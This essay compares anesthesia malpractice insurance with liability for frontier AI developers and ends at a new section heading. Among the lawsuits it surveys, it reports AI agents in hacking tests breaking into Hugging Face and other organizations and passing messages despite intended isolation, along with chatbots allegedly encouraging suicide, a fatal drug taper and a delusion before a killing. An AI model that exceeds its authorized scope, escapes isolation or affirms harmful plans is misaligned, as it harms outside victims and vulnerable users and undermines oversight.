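# Why the liability and insurance route that enforced anesthesia monitoring may not work for frontier AI developers

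## How claims and insurers came to enforce anesthesia monitoring

In the mid-1980s American anesthesiologists adopted minimum rules for monitoring patients under anesthesia. A qualified person had to stay in the room throughout the operation and continually check the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. No regulator imposed these rules. Some fifteen years later, Islam and Auerbach's *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* found that no American regulation required monitoring, but that compliance with the profession's own standards was nearly universal. Much of the pressure to comply came from malpractice lawsuits and from the companies that insured doctors against them.

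If lawsuits and insurance could make a safety practice nearly universal in anesthesia without a regulator, they might do the same for frontier artificial intelligence (AI) developers, the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The argument against this is that the anesthesia route depended on several conditions that these companies may not meet. Writers on anesthesia safety and writers on AI liability have mostly worked separately, so the comparison is an inference from their work rather than an established finding.

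### Negligence, liability insurance and moral hazard

Tort law lets an injured person claim money, called damages, from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Most malpractice claims allege negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care.

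The standard of care is the conduct that a court expects of a reasonable person or professional in the defendant's position. Few jurors know what a reasonable anesthesiologist does when a ventilator alarm sounds, so the parties call expert witnesses to explain it. A doctor therefore has a good defense if they did what competent colleagues would have done, and a weak one otherwise. A written professional standard makes the claimant's task easier because it records what the profession expects.

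Damages also give potential defendants a reason to take care. *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.* (Hyman and Silver, 2005), a study of malpractice law and patient safety, describes the usual view among tort scholars that people who must pay for the results of their own negligence will spend money to avoid it. But when a doctor or company has liability insurance, it pays a regular premium and the insurer pays the damages, up to a policy limit and apart from any kinds of loss the contract excludes. Because the insurer bears most of the loss, the insured has less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard.

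An insurer that ignored moral hazard would lose money, and *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) describes the tools insurers use against it. An insurer can charge risky customers more, make cover conditional on a precaution, inspect the premises or refuse to insure at all. It also has claims data, which show how often past claims occurred, what caused them and what it paid. An anesthesiologist might see one catastrophe in a career, while the insurer has records of many. The idea that insurers reduce harm by these means is called regulation by insurance, and anesthesia is one of its best examples.

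### From Harvard's claims to a national standard

Hyman and Silver cite studies from the 1970s and 1980s that put anesthesia deaths at between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10,000 administrations. In April 1982 ABC broadcast "The Deep Sleep: 6,000 Will Die or Suffer Brain Damage", and for months afterwards patients arriving in operating rooms asked whether they were safe. Ellison Pierce, a Harvard anesthesiologist who led the profession's safety campaign, recalled that in many areas his colleagues paid two or three times the average malpractice premium for physicians, and that by the early 1980s they doubted they could stay insured without drastic action.

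*ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anesthesiologists made up 3% of the faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for over 12% of malpractice payouts. Eichhorn chaired the committee that wrote the Harvard rules, so his account is first-hand, but he is also an interested party.

The hospitals' insurer was the Controlled Risk Insurance Company (CRICO). The Harvard medical community both owned CRICO and bought cover from it, according to Pandya, Majid and Desai's *The Origins, Evolution, and Spread of Anesthesia Monitoring Standards*. This made CRICO a captive insurer, meaning one owned by the organization it insures. CRICO wanted to know whether major anesthesia accidents were preventable. Jeffrey Cooper, a researcher on anesthesia accidents who sat on the committee, writes in *CRICO's Patient Safety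 Leadership*, a letter to the magazine PSQH, that CRICO's director of loss prevention, James Holzer, implored the chiefs of anesthesia to deal with the causes of the claims. This was unusual because, Cooper writes, insurers and physicians' organizations of the time generally responded to rising malpractice costs with a strong courtroom defense and lobbying for legal limits on payouts.

The chiefs appointed a committee drawn from the affiliated hospitals. Eichhorn got access to the closed malpractice claims, summarized them and reviewed them with the other members. They concluded that the most important problem the cases shared was failure to monitor the patient adequately. In 1985 the Harvard anesthesia departments adopted mandatory minimum standards, and in August 1986 the medical journal *JAMA* published them as *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*.

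The requirements were modest. An anesthetist had to be present throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, display the heart's electrical activity continuously, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously, each by at least one listed method. Every anesthesia machine needed an oxygen analyzer, and every mechanical ventilator needed a device to detect a disconnected breathing circuit. Staff also had to keep a means of measuring the patient's temperature within reach. The *JAMA* paper presented these measures as affordable and achievable in all settings, and reported that the expected resistance never appeared.

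According to Cooper, the committee chose requirements that most colleagues already met, to make the idea of a binding standard acceptable and set a precedent for later ones. It left out the pulse oximeter because it expected influential older anesthesiologists to object to a device they thought unnecessary. Cooper says this omission almost split the committee.

A pulse oximeter measures the oxygen saturation of the blood, which is how much of the hemoglobin that can carry oxygen is doing so. As LIMSWiki's *Pulse oximetry* explains, the device passes two wavelengths of light through tissue to a sensor and uses the pulsing of arterial blood to separate its signal from the rest. It needs no needle and gives a continuous reading, whereas the older method was to look at the patient's color.

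The national standard followed quickly. As president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists in 1984, Pierce had started a committee on standards of care, and Eichhorn, its secretary, brought it the unpublished Harvard rules. *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards* (Eichhorn, 1987) reported that the committee also reviewed case files from Harvard's insurer, the State of Washington and the Society's study of closed claims. The Society's House of Delegates approved the resulting standard on October 21, 1986.

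The text printed by the American Society of Anesthesiologists (1987) has two parts. Standard I required qualified personnel in the room throughout. Standard II required continual evaluation of oxygenation, ventilation, circulation and temperature, and gave an objective and methods for each. For example, it required an oxygen analyzer with a working low-oxygen alarm when general anesthesia was given through a machine, and an audible disconnection alarm when a mechanical ventilator was used. The responsible anesthesiologist could waive certain marked requirements, but the standards recommended noting the reasons in the patient's record. The standards did not cover childbirth or pain management.

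Pulse oximetry was only "encouraged" in 1986 because the committee had doubts about the price, supply and consistency of the instruments. At the 1989 annual meeting, the Society's delegates voted to make it effectively compulsory. *Further Changes in Basic Monitoring Standards Proposed* (Eichhorn, 1990) gives January 1, 1990 as the effective date. The amended wording called for "a quantitative method of assessing oxygenation such as pulse oximetry", which in principle allowed another device, but no popular competitor existed.

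### From an injury to a changed practice

Misplaced breathing tubes show how claims and insurers came to enforce monitoring. To ventilate an unconscious patient, the anesthetist passes a tube into the windpipe. If the tube goes into the esophagus instead, the gas goes to the stomach and the brain runs short of oxygen within minutes.

When a patient or family sues over an injury, the insurer collects the medical records, witnesses' accounts and expert opinions in one file. The claim closes when the claimant drops it, the parties settle or a court decides it. Karen Posner reported in a 2001 article (reproduced in Eichhorn, 2025, *40 Years of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation*) that anesthesia claims took from six months to over ten years to close. On average, five years passed between an injury and its entry in the Society's database.

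The third link was a pattern found in that database. Volunteer anesthesiologists went through insurers' closed files and wrote a standardized summary of each, so that reviewers could compare cases from many companies. By 1990 the reviewers could see that unrecognized esophageal intubation persisted while other major accidents seemed to be falling steeply. They could also see that in a great many of these cases the practitioner had missed the error because they had listened to the chest and believed the breath sounds were right.

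The Society's committee then proposed that practitioners verify the placement of every breathing tube by detecting carbon dioxide in the exhaled gas. Exhaled breath contains carbon dioxide and the stomach yields very little, so the test shows where the tube has gone. The committee did not require a capnograph, the machine that measures the gas breath by breath, because many operating rooms had none and a simpler test would do. The Society adopted the change. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *ASA Standards Amended* gives January 1, 1991 as the effective date and attributes the change directly to the closed-claims findings.

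At the fifth link, a court or an insurer comes to expect the precaution. In *Washington v. Washington Hosp. Center*, a District of Columbia case, a patient suffered catastrophic brain injury in November 1987 after an improper intubation that nobody caught in time. The nurse, one of the doctors and their insurer settled during the trial, leaving the question of whether the hospital had been negligent in not supplying a capnograph. According to the summary of the evidence in CaseBriefsCo's *Washington v. Washington Hospital Center*, John Tinker, an anesthesiologist from the University of Iowa, testified that his hospital had put carbon dioxide monitors in every operating room by early 1986 and that many others were converting by 1987. The defendant's own chairman of anesthesiology had requested the monitors on a requisition form, warning that without them the hospital would "fail to meet the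 national standard of care". The chairman nonetheless gave the opinion that no standard on monitoring equipment existed in November 1987. The jury found against the hospital, and the appeals court affirmed the verdict, as Cass (1991) reported in *Standards of Care and Capnography*.

In November 1987 the Society still only encouraged carbon dioxide monitoring, so the jury held the hospital to a practice that leading institutions had adopted but the profession had not yet made compulsory. Courts could therefore hold a hospital to a practice before it became a written rule, as long as experts could point to hospitals already following it.

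The legal threat was clearer where a written rule existed. Eichhorn recalls that both committees deliberately chose the words "standards of care" over "guidelines", and he calls an injury during willful deviation "a guaranteed automatic loser" in court. Eichhorn is a doctor, and his account simplifies the law. A claimant would still have to prove that the deviation caused the injury, and some of the requirements could be waived. But an anesthesiologist reading the newsletter in 1987 probably took away the same message. Insurers added financial pressure, and some later lowered premiums for practitioners who followed the standards.

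The last link is compliance. Hyman and Silver describe the whole sequence as a feedback loop in which providers put up with lawsuits and premiums until improving care becomes cheaper than paying claims, then find and fix what is going wrong, and claims fall. They also describe this happening at a single hospital. A resident turned off a patient's oxygen instead of the nitrous oxide, and the patient died. The hospital disclosed the error, settled, and then sent a team to investigate. The machine turned out to be a British model, unlike the others in the building, with no built-in alarm. Administrators withdrew it, replaced older machines, and made sure every machine would sound an alarm for an unsafe gas mixture.

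### How much of the change liability caused

Hyman and Silver give liability most of the credit. They argue that anesthesiologists worked hard on safety because they were exposed to malpractice suits, and that the Society was able to bring a reluctant profession along only because two insurance crises and a hostile television program had made neglect too damaging. They rely mainly on Pierce, who admitted that he and other physicians had long known that many anesthesia deaths were preventable while the profession did little about them. Pierce was in a position to know why the leaders acted when they did, so his account is good evidence of that. It is weaker evidence of why thousands of practitioners changed what they did in the operating room.

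By Eichhorn's own account, most American anesthesiologists already followed the 1986 requirements in some form, and the resolution passed easily for that reason. Liability may therefore have reinforced a change more than it caused one.

It may still have made a large difference by changing what a minority of practitioners did. Hornbein (1987), in a summary of the Harvard paper, hoped that most readers would say they had been doing these things for years, but noted that in national insurance data many accident cases lacked even basic monitoring. If the accidents clustered among the minority who did not monitor, a rule that changed only their practice could prevent a large share of them. Eichhorn mentions practitioners who, into the 1980s, would leave a patient on a ventilator and go for a break, and the threat of a lost lawsuit is well suited to changing that kind of behavior.

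It is harder to tell why hospitals adopted oximetry. Early in 1987 Pierce projected that by the end of 1988 manufacturers would have sold enough oximeters for every operating room in the country, and the requirement took effect a year after that. If he was roughly right, the Society required a device that hospitals had mostly bought already. Fear of lawsuits may have been one of their reasons for buying it, but the record offers no way to separate that motive from the device's usefulness.

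The effect on deaths is disputed. Islam and Auerbach report that major accidents at Harvard fell after the standards, but not by a statistically significant amount, and that a randomized trial of pulse oximetry in 20,802 patients found no difference in hospital mortality.

Surgeons, cardiologists and obstetricians also faced malpractice suits, yet Hyman and Silver single out anesthesia as the only area of medical practice to approach industrial standards of reliability. They also discuss the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large investigation of injuries and lawsuits in New York hospitals, which found fewer negligent injuries where the risk of a claim was higher but could not rule out chance. Hyman and Silver explain such weak results by noting that injured patients seldom sue, so most negligence costs the negligent party nothing. That may not be the full explanation, but exposure to lawsuits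 does not seem to have been enough by itself to make anesthesia so reliable, and the specialty had other advantages.

### The argument about frontier AI

Those other things can be written as premises. The liability and insurance route worked for anesthesia monitoring because:

1. Injuries were frequent and traceable. Enough patients came to harm, and investigators could tie the harm to a particular lapse, for the claims to form a pattern.
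2. There was an agreed practice. Experts could tell a jury what a competent anesthesiologist does, and from 1986 the profession had it in writing.
3. The precaution was cheap and checkable. A hospital could afford it, and a reviewer could find out afterwards whether anyone had taken it.
4. Defendants were able to pay. Doctors and hospitals had insurance or assets, so a judgment against them meant real money.
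5. Insurers were willing to enforce. CRICO went on covering anesthesiologists and used its claims data to press them for prevention.

Frontier AI, the argument continues, lacks some or all of these conditions. So the route may not transfer.

The history supports some of these premises better than others. The first two follow from it almost directly, because without a run of similar claims Eichhorn's committee would have had nothing to review, and without Iowa's monitors Tinker would have had little to tell the jury. The fifth rests largely on one insurer, a customer-owned company that, by Cooper's account, behaved differently from most of the industry. A single success also cannot prove that all of its circumstances were necessary. An industry might manage without one of the five if something else served the same purpose, as when a legislature writes into law a practice that experts have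 failed to agree on.

Even if every premise holds, it follows only that the process that led from Harvard's claim files to monitoring in the operating room may fail for AI developers. Liability could still compensate people injured by AI systems and make developers more careful in some other way.

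## Whether injuries are frequent and traceable enough to price

The first premise contains two conditions, and an industry can meet one without the other. Injuries are frequent if enough of them happen in similar circumstances for someone to work out a rate. They are traceable if an investigator can identify the victim, the cause and the party responsible. Car crashes are both frequent and traceable. Lung disease from city air is frequent, but nobody can trace a particular case to a particular exhaust pipe. Dam failures are rare but usually easy to trace. Insurers need an injury rate to set premiums, and they need to trace injuries to know whose premium to raise and which precaution to ask for.

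### How anesthesia claims became rates and causes

Whitcher, Ream and colleagues (1988), in *Anesthetic mishaps and the cost of monitoring*, reviewed insurance data and found about 1.5 paid claims for every 10,000 anesthetics. They called this a conservative estimate of how often anesthesia caused preventable serious injury, which is reasonable because some injured patients never sue. From the same data, they put malpractice premiums for the anesthesiologist and hospital together at $69,429 per operating room per year.

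At that rate, an anesthesiologist who gave 1,000 anesthetics a year would face a paid claim about once in seven years. Pierce (1986) complained in *Risk Modification in Anesthesiology* that mishaps were so rare for any one anesthetist or hospital that staff and administrators lost interest in them. But he also put the national total at about 20 million anesthetics a year, which at the 1988 rate would give insurers about 3,000 paid claims a year to compare.

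Suppose an insurer covers hospitals that together give 200,000 anesthetics. At 1.5 paid claims per 10,000, it should expect 30 claims. The hospitals then adopt a form of monitoring that halves the rate, so the next 200,000 anesthetics should bring about 15. The insurer has to judge whether the drop could be luck, since a count expected to be 30 typically varies by five or six in either direction even when nothing has changed. If monitoring had done nothing, each of the 45 claims would have been equally likely to come in either period. A split of 30 to 15, or one more favorable to monitoring, would then occur about 2% of the time, which is rare enough for the insurer to act on. An insurer with a tenth of the business would see three claims followed by one or two, which is too few to tell whether monitoring had helped.

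The assumed halving has some basis, because Whitcher and colleagues estimated that a fuller set of monitors would avoid 50% of incidents, but that was a forecast. Real comparisons were harder to interpret than the example because practice was changing in other ways at the same time and claims took years to close. Even Harvard's nine hospitals had too few major accidents for the fall after 1985 to be statistically significant.

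A rate also doesn't show what went wrong. Anesthesiologists had two methods for finding out. One was reviewing closed claims. Pierce lists the problems that recurred in them, including inadequate ventilation, breathing tubes in the esophagus, disconnected ventilators and overdoses. The other was the critical-incident study, which collects errors and equipment failures whether or not they harmed the patient. Near misses are more common than injuries and often have the same causes, so these studies gave researchers more cases to study.

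Anesthesia had neither complete data nor certain attribution when it adopted its standards. Pierce called the available data "meager at best" and noted that reviewers classified cases differently, which made them hard to compare. In one hospital study he cites, investigators found a specific anesthetic error behind only 75% of the cardiac arrests due to anesthesia. He also warned that an unknown number of bad outcomes came from the patient's disease or an unusual reaction and were nobody's fault. But anesthetic procedures could be counted, there were a few thousand claims a year, and a small number of causes kept recurring. The test for AI developers should be no stricter than that.

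### What an absence of catastrophes can prove

Writers on frontier AI worry most about catastrophic harms, on the scale named in California's AI safety law SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage) or larger. Insurers have no such event on record to study, and a run of years without one gives them only slight evidence about the risk.

Suppose five developers have each operated for four years without causing a catastrophe, which makes twenty developer-years. If each developer has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance of seeing none in twenty developer-years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. Statisticians usually set the 95% upper bound on *p* at the value that would give such a record only a 5% chance of occurring. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 14%. The record therefore doesn't rule out a risk of about one catastrophe every seven years for each developer.

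The record is even less useful for telling small risks apart. Twenty quiet years have an 82% chance of happening if the true risk is 1% a year and a 99.8% chance if it is 0.01%, so a quiet record does little to show which figure is right. For an insurer providing $1 billion of cover, a 1% annual risk of a total loss costs $10 million a year on average, while a 0.01% risk costs $100,000. Ruling out a 1% risk at the same standard of proof would take about 300 quiet developer-years, and ruling out a 0.01% risk would take about 30,000.

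This arithmetic overstates how much the data can show, because it treats the years as independent and the technology as constant. Developers train similar models by similar methods, so a weakness in one company's system may well exist in the others', and twenty developer-years then carry less information than twenty separate trials. A fourth-year model is also a different product from a first-year one. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, which applies the idea to frontier AI, Trout (2025) notes that large changes in a technology make it hard for insurers to predict which precautions will pay for themselves.

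Someone can still set a price by assuming a rate of loss. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) accepts that conventional underwriting needs a stable record of damages, which AI lacks, and proposes catastrophe bonds instead. Investors would put up a fund, collect a high yearly return, and lose some or all of the money if a defined AI disaster occurred. The article assumes an expected loss of 2% of the fund per year and adds four to six times that amount to compensate investors for uncertainty, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% of the fund each year. It doesn't explain how it arrived at the 2%, and twenty developer-years without a disaster are too few to derive that figure.

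Investors might accept those terms, but most of the payment would compensate them for not knowing the risk. The proposal would sensibly vary each developer's charge according to an index of its safety practices, but nobody could yet check that index against losses. The anesthesia insurer in the example could see claims fall from 30 to 15 after hospitals changed their practices, while a catastrophe investor would have no comparable way to learn that a safeguard had worked.

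### The chatbot lawsuits

However, people have been suing AI companies over smaller-scale injuries, including deaths and violence, since 2024. This excludes the copyright cases, which concern training data.

Megan Garcia brought one of the first suits that October, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following a long attachment to a chatbot. She sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, and Google, which had rehired its founders. Duffy (2026), in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reported that the defendants settled her case and four others in January 2026 and that the terms were not immediately available. Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, according to Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

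OpenAI faces many more lawsuits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in 2025. Later suits involve adults as well as children, and CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes one by the mother of a 40-year-old man. By the autumn of 2026, a California court had gathered many of these cases into one coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints on October 13 and 14 alone: eight from state attorneys general, four from private individuals and one proposed class action over children's data. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not.

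Another group of cases concerns a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old ChatGPT user killed eight people in February 2026. *More Suits Filed Blaming ChatGPT In Canada School Shooting* (Field, 2026) reports that teachers, staff and students who survived filed 30 more suits in California on a single day in September. Later that month, OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss, according to *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026). *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (Infobae, 2026) reports that on December 3 the judge refused to keep most of the shooter's conversations secret, letting OpenAI hide little beyond passages with instructions for making weapons.

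AI does have a claims history, at least for injuries involving chatbots, but it is a poor one for pricing. The Character.AI settlements give outsiders no figures for what a death involving a chatbot costs a defendant. There is also no agreed unit of exposure. Whitcher and colleagues could divide claims by the number of anesthetics given, whereas an actuary would have to divide chatbot claims by users, conversations, or conversations with people in distress, and only the developer can count those.

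AI products also change faster than courts resolve cases. City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* concerns a Seattle woman who died on or about February 12, 2026 after using GPT-4o. OpenAI removed that model from the consumer version of ChatGPT the next day. Her parents sued in late October, and OpenAI replied that the model was no longer available and that newer ones were better at recognizing urgent situations. Anesthesia claims took about five years to reach the profession's database, but they were still relevant because human anatomy had not changed and a breathing tube could still go into the esophagus instead of the windpipe.

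The number of suits may not track the number of injuries either. A few law firms and advocacy groups represent many of the plaintiffs, and each publicized case probably leads other families to contact a lawyer. Anesthesia had a similar problem, and Pierce thought the profession's own attention to mishaps had encouraged people to sue.

Most of these defects should shrink with time. Trials will establish the size of damages, the coordinated proceeding will bring similar cases before one court, and a duty to report incidents would help insurers estimate exposure. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, observes that private insurers have historically handled simple risks with identifiable victims and measurable harm best, and that some AI harms already fit this description. If causation can be proved, chatbot injuries could resemble the anesthesia claims of the early 1980s within a few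 years.

### Proving that the AI system caused the harm

To prove causation, a claimant has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's lapse, and that the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. The second requirement is called proximate cause.

The Seattle case shows how much a claimant can sometimes document. Wan Bowen, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy, asked ChatGPT about reducing her anti-seizure drug. According to the complaint, the model wrote a day-by-day schedule that reduced her dose to zero in about 25 days. She died about two days after the last dose. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and the level of the drug in her body was about a fifth of the lower limit of the usual range. Her neurologist told the *New York Times* that advising her to stop a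 drug that worked would have been malpractice.

The chat log preserves ChatGPT's advice word for word, which probably makes it a more complete record than almost any anesthesia file. But it doesn't show what Wan would have done without that advice. She wanted to stop taking the drug because she feared it was affecting her speech in job interviews, so OpenAI could argue that she would have tapered it anyway. No court has ruled on her parents' allegations.

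Suicide cases are harder because the injury depends partly on a decision by the victim. In its answer to the Raine suit, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI questions whether the death can be attributed to any "cause" and blames the boy's misuse of the product. In October the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, filed a similar suit. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they say a police investigation identified long, personalized philosophical discussions with an AI as a contributing factor in his death. A contributing factor can be enough in law, but it is much weaker data than a finding that a breathing tube was in the wrong place, because the insurer can't use it to estimate how much of the loss a change to the product would prevent.

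The causal question changes again when the user harms somebody else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. His estate sued in federal court and hers in state court. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, as Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports. He reasoned that whether the model caused the son's suicide by encouraging self-harm was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the mother's death by encouraging harm to others. The same conversations can therefore support one claim but not the other.

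If an attacker uses an AI system to help plan an attack on people, victims who sue the developer first have to find out that he used one and which one it was. They have to show that its help mattered, although he might have got the same information from a textbook, a search engine or a rival model. They also have to show that a reasonable safeguard would have stopped him, since a careful developer's model can still help a criminal. Even then, the developer can argue that the crime was the attacker's own free act. Courts have often treated a deliberate crime by a third person as breaking the chain of causation, unless the defendant should have foreseen it.

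The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs may avoid part of this problem. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI detected violent conversations, closed the user's account in June 2025 and failed to tell the police. OpenAI has said that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk, and has acknowledged that the user returned with a second account. On this theory, whether a warning in June would have prevented the attack the following February matters more than whether ChatGPT taught the shooter anything. According to *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026), the province argues that the most important evidence is OpenAI's chat logs and internal review records.

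Those cases at least involve one company, one product and a known user. Tran describes longer chains, in which a firm in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that an American company has released for anyone to use. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local firm is fairly clearly responsible, but it is unsettled whether the American developer is too. Tran argues that claimants are at a systematic disadvantage because of such chains and because it is hard to see why a neural network produced a given output.

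The anesthesia route depends on traceable losses, because a loss that nobody can trace to the developer does not become a paid claim, enter the insurer's records or raise anyone's premium. Trout concedes that insurers face significant extra hurdles in reducing losses that involve crime or intentional misuse. Many of the catastrophes that people fear from AI, such as an attack with a biological weapon or on a power grid, would involve crime or misuse.

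### The agent intrusions of 2026

Causation is simpler when there is no human attacker. In July 2026, AI agents, systems that take a series of actions on their own to complete a task, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking ability, according to its August *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

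At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models had released software that ran on 15 systems, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

In each case there were identifiable victims, a known developer and no user to share the blame. But identifying the developer relied heavily on the developers' own records. Hugging Face could see that someone had attacked it, but OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Without that admission, the incident might have been recorded as an ordinary hack by unknown attackers, and no insurer would have counted it as an AI loss.

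The state attorneys general cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face in their October complaints, and Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents. None of the thirteen complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe comes from an organization that agents broke into. Such organizations may prefer to settle privately, or may have lost too little to make suing for compensation worthwhile.

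The intrusions provide little loss data because there are few of them and their dollar losses are not public. They are closer to anesthesia's critical incidents, which were useful because they showed how things went wrong before anyone had died. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that insurers specializing in AI put the biggest developers' potential liabilities at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Those insurers may benefit from high estimates because they sell cover, and the wide range suggests that there is little evidence on which to base an estimate.

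### Whether small losses predict large ones

Anesthesia insurers already had claims for the deaths and brain injuries they wanted to prevent, so a rule drawn from those claims applied directly to the worst outcomes. An AI insurer would have to extrapolate from the claims it has to a catastrophe it has never seen.

How well insurers can use smaller injuries to price catastrophes depends on whether the two have a common cause. The chatbot suits are mostly about a model that agrees too readily with a distressed person over weeks of conversation. Fixing this completely might do nothing to stop a competent user from getting help with a weapon. The agent intrusions are better evidence, because a system that exceeds its authority during a test could also do so when it controls something more important. But whether breaking into a company's computers would cause 50 deaths depends on facts about the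 target that insurers can't learn from the earlier incidents.

An insurer that sets prices from past claims can also undercharge for rare catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that chatbot injuries cost developers $100 million a year in damages, and that there is also a 1% chance each year of a $10 billion catastrophe. Each risk then costs an average of $100 million a year. In most decades the insurer would see only the chatbot claims, so it would charge half of what it needed.

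Insurers have made this kind of mistake before. Trout recounts that before September 11, 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers hardly reacted. The 2001 attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. This suggests that a record of smaller losses is useful only to someone already looking for a larger one.

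### Pricing from models instead of claims

The best reply to this is that insurers price some rare disasters without a long record of them. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, argues that when past losses are few, insurers can use causal modeling, in which they try to work out how a disaster would happen and estimate the probability of each step.

A simplified reactor shows the method. Suppose a serious fault occurs once in ten years, the main safety system fails in one of every 50 faults, and the backup fails in one of every 40 of those cases. Multiplying the three gives one disaster in 20,000 years. Engineers can make this estimate without ever having seen the disaster, because they can test pumps and valves and know how often they fail. The weak point is the assumption that the failures are independent. If whatever disables the main system also disables the backup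 half of the time, the estimate becomes one disaster in 1,000 years.

Trout tests the reply on four kinds of insurance, and nuclear power is his strongest case. American insurers formed a pool to cover reactors after the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required operators to carry insurance and provided government support for losses beyond it. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers were assuming about one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study, the Rasmussen Report of 1975, had estimated one in every 20,000 reactor-years. A retrospective study in 1992 found that the insurers' figure was more accurate.

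This result is impressive, but it does not clearly favor causal models, because the Rasmussen Report was itself a causal model, probably the most elaborate of its time, and its estimate was too low. The 1981 study also appeared two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the premiums may have reflected that accident. Trout adds that policy limits protect the nuclear insurers from the largest losses, and that the insurers have not substantially raised their maximum cover since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

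Trout's cyber case rests on loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. A healthy ratio is usually between 40% and 60%. In 2017 two large attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, yet the industry's ratio was only 32.4%. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to criminals exploiting the pandemic, so he counts it as a failure to foresee the pandemic. That seems generous, since an insurer that pays far more in cyber claims than it expected has mispriced cyber cover, whatever the cause. He also acknowledges that cyber insurers stay profitable partly by excluding or capping catastrophic losses.

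Insurers had mixed results with pandemics. Life insurers had modeled epidemics for years and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some that believed their policies excluded pandemics lost in court. Terrorism insurance clearly failed after 2001, when insurers withdrew cover or raised prices so steeply that Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Modeling firms have since developed terrorism models, which underwriters regard as very uncertain but better than nothing.

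Trout explains the pattern by distinguishing known unknowns from unknown unknowns. Known unknowns are risks that insurers recognize without being sure how likely or severe they are, such as a reactor meltdown, and insurers price them fairly well. Insurers have been ruined by unknown unknowns, which are risks they never considered. He concludes that identifying new threats early is a large part of an insurer's job, since even a poor model of a risk seems to improve pricing a great deal.

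By this definition, most AI catastrophes that people discuss are known unknowns. Researchers have written at length about biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and systems that escape control, so an insurer could not claim surprise. But the distinction is easier to draw afterward than beforehand. Insurers knew about terrorism in 2000, yet Trout classifies September 11 as an unknown unknown because its scale surprised them. An AI catastrophe could likewise be of a familiar kind but surprising in scale. METR reports that the agents in the July test were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An underwriter pricing that test in June would have needed to estimate the probability of such an exchange, but probably would not have considered the possibility.

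A risk model for AI also has worse inputs than one for a reactor. Testers can measure how often a safeguard fails when they attack it, and insurers already base many AI policies on such simulated testing. But nobody can test how many people will attempt an attack next year or how they will adapt to the safeguards. A new AI system may change all of these figures at once.

Trout accepts that pricing an individual company's risk would be very difficult, but argues that crude prices still do some good. An insurer could charge according to the size of a developer's operations and the sectors its products serve, which would discourage reckless expansion. It could also refuse cover to a company that lacked a particular safeguard. Both points are fair, but a premium based on size would be the same for a careful developer as for a careless one of the same size, whereas the anesthesia route worked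 by encouraging care. An insurer would also have to know which safeguards matter before it could refuse cover to a company for lacking one.

Nuclear insurers know enough to rate reactors without a record of many meltdowns, because nuclear engineers broadly agree on what a well-run plant looks like. The insurers inspect each reactor and add surcharges to the premium based on what they find. Their ratings correlate with the regulator's own reports.

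## Whether there is an agreed practice to hold a developer to

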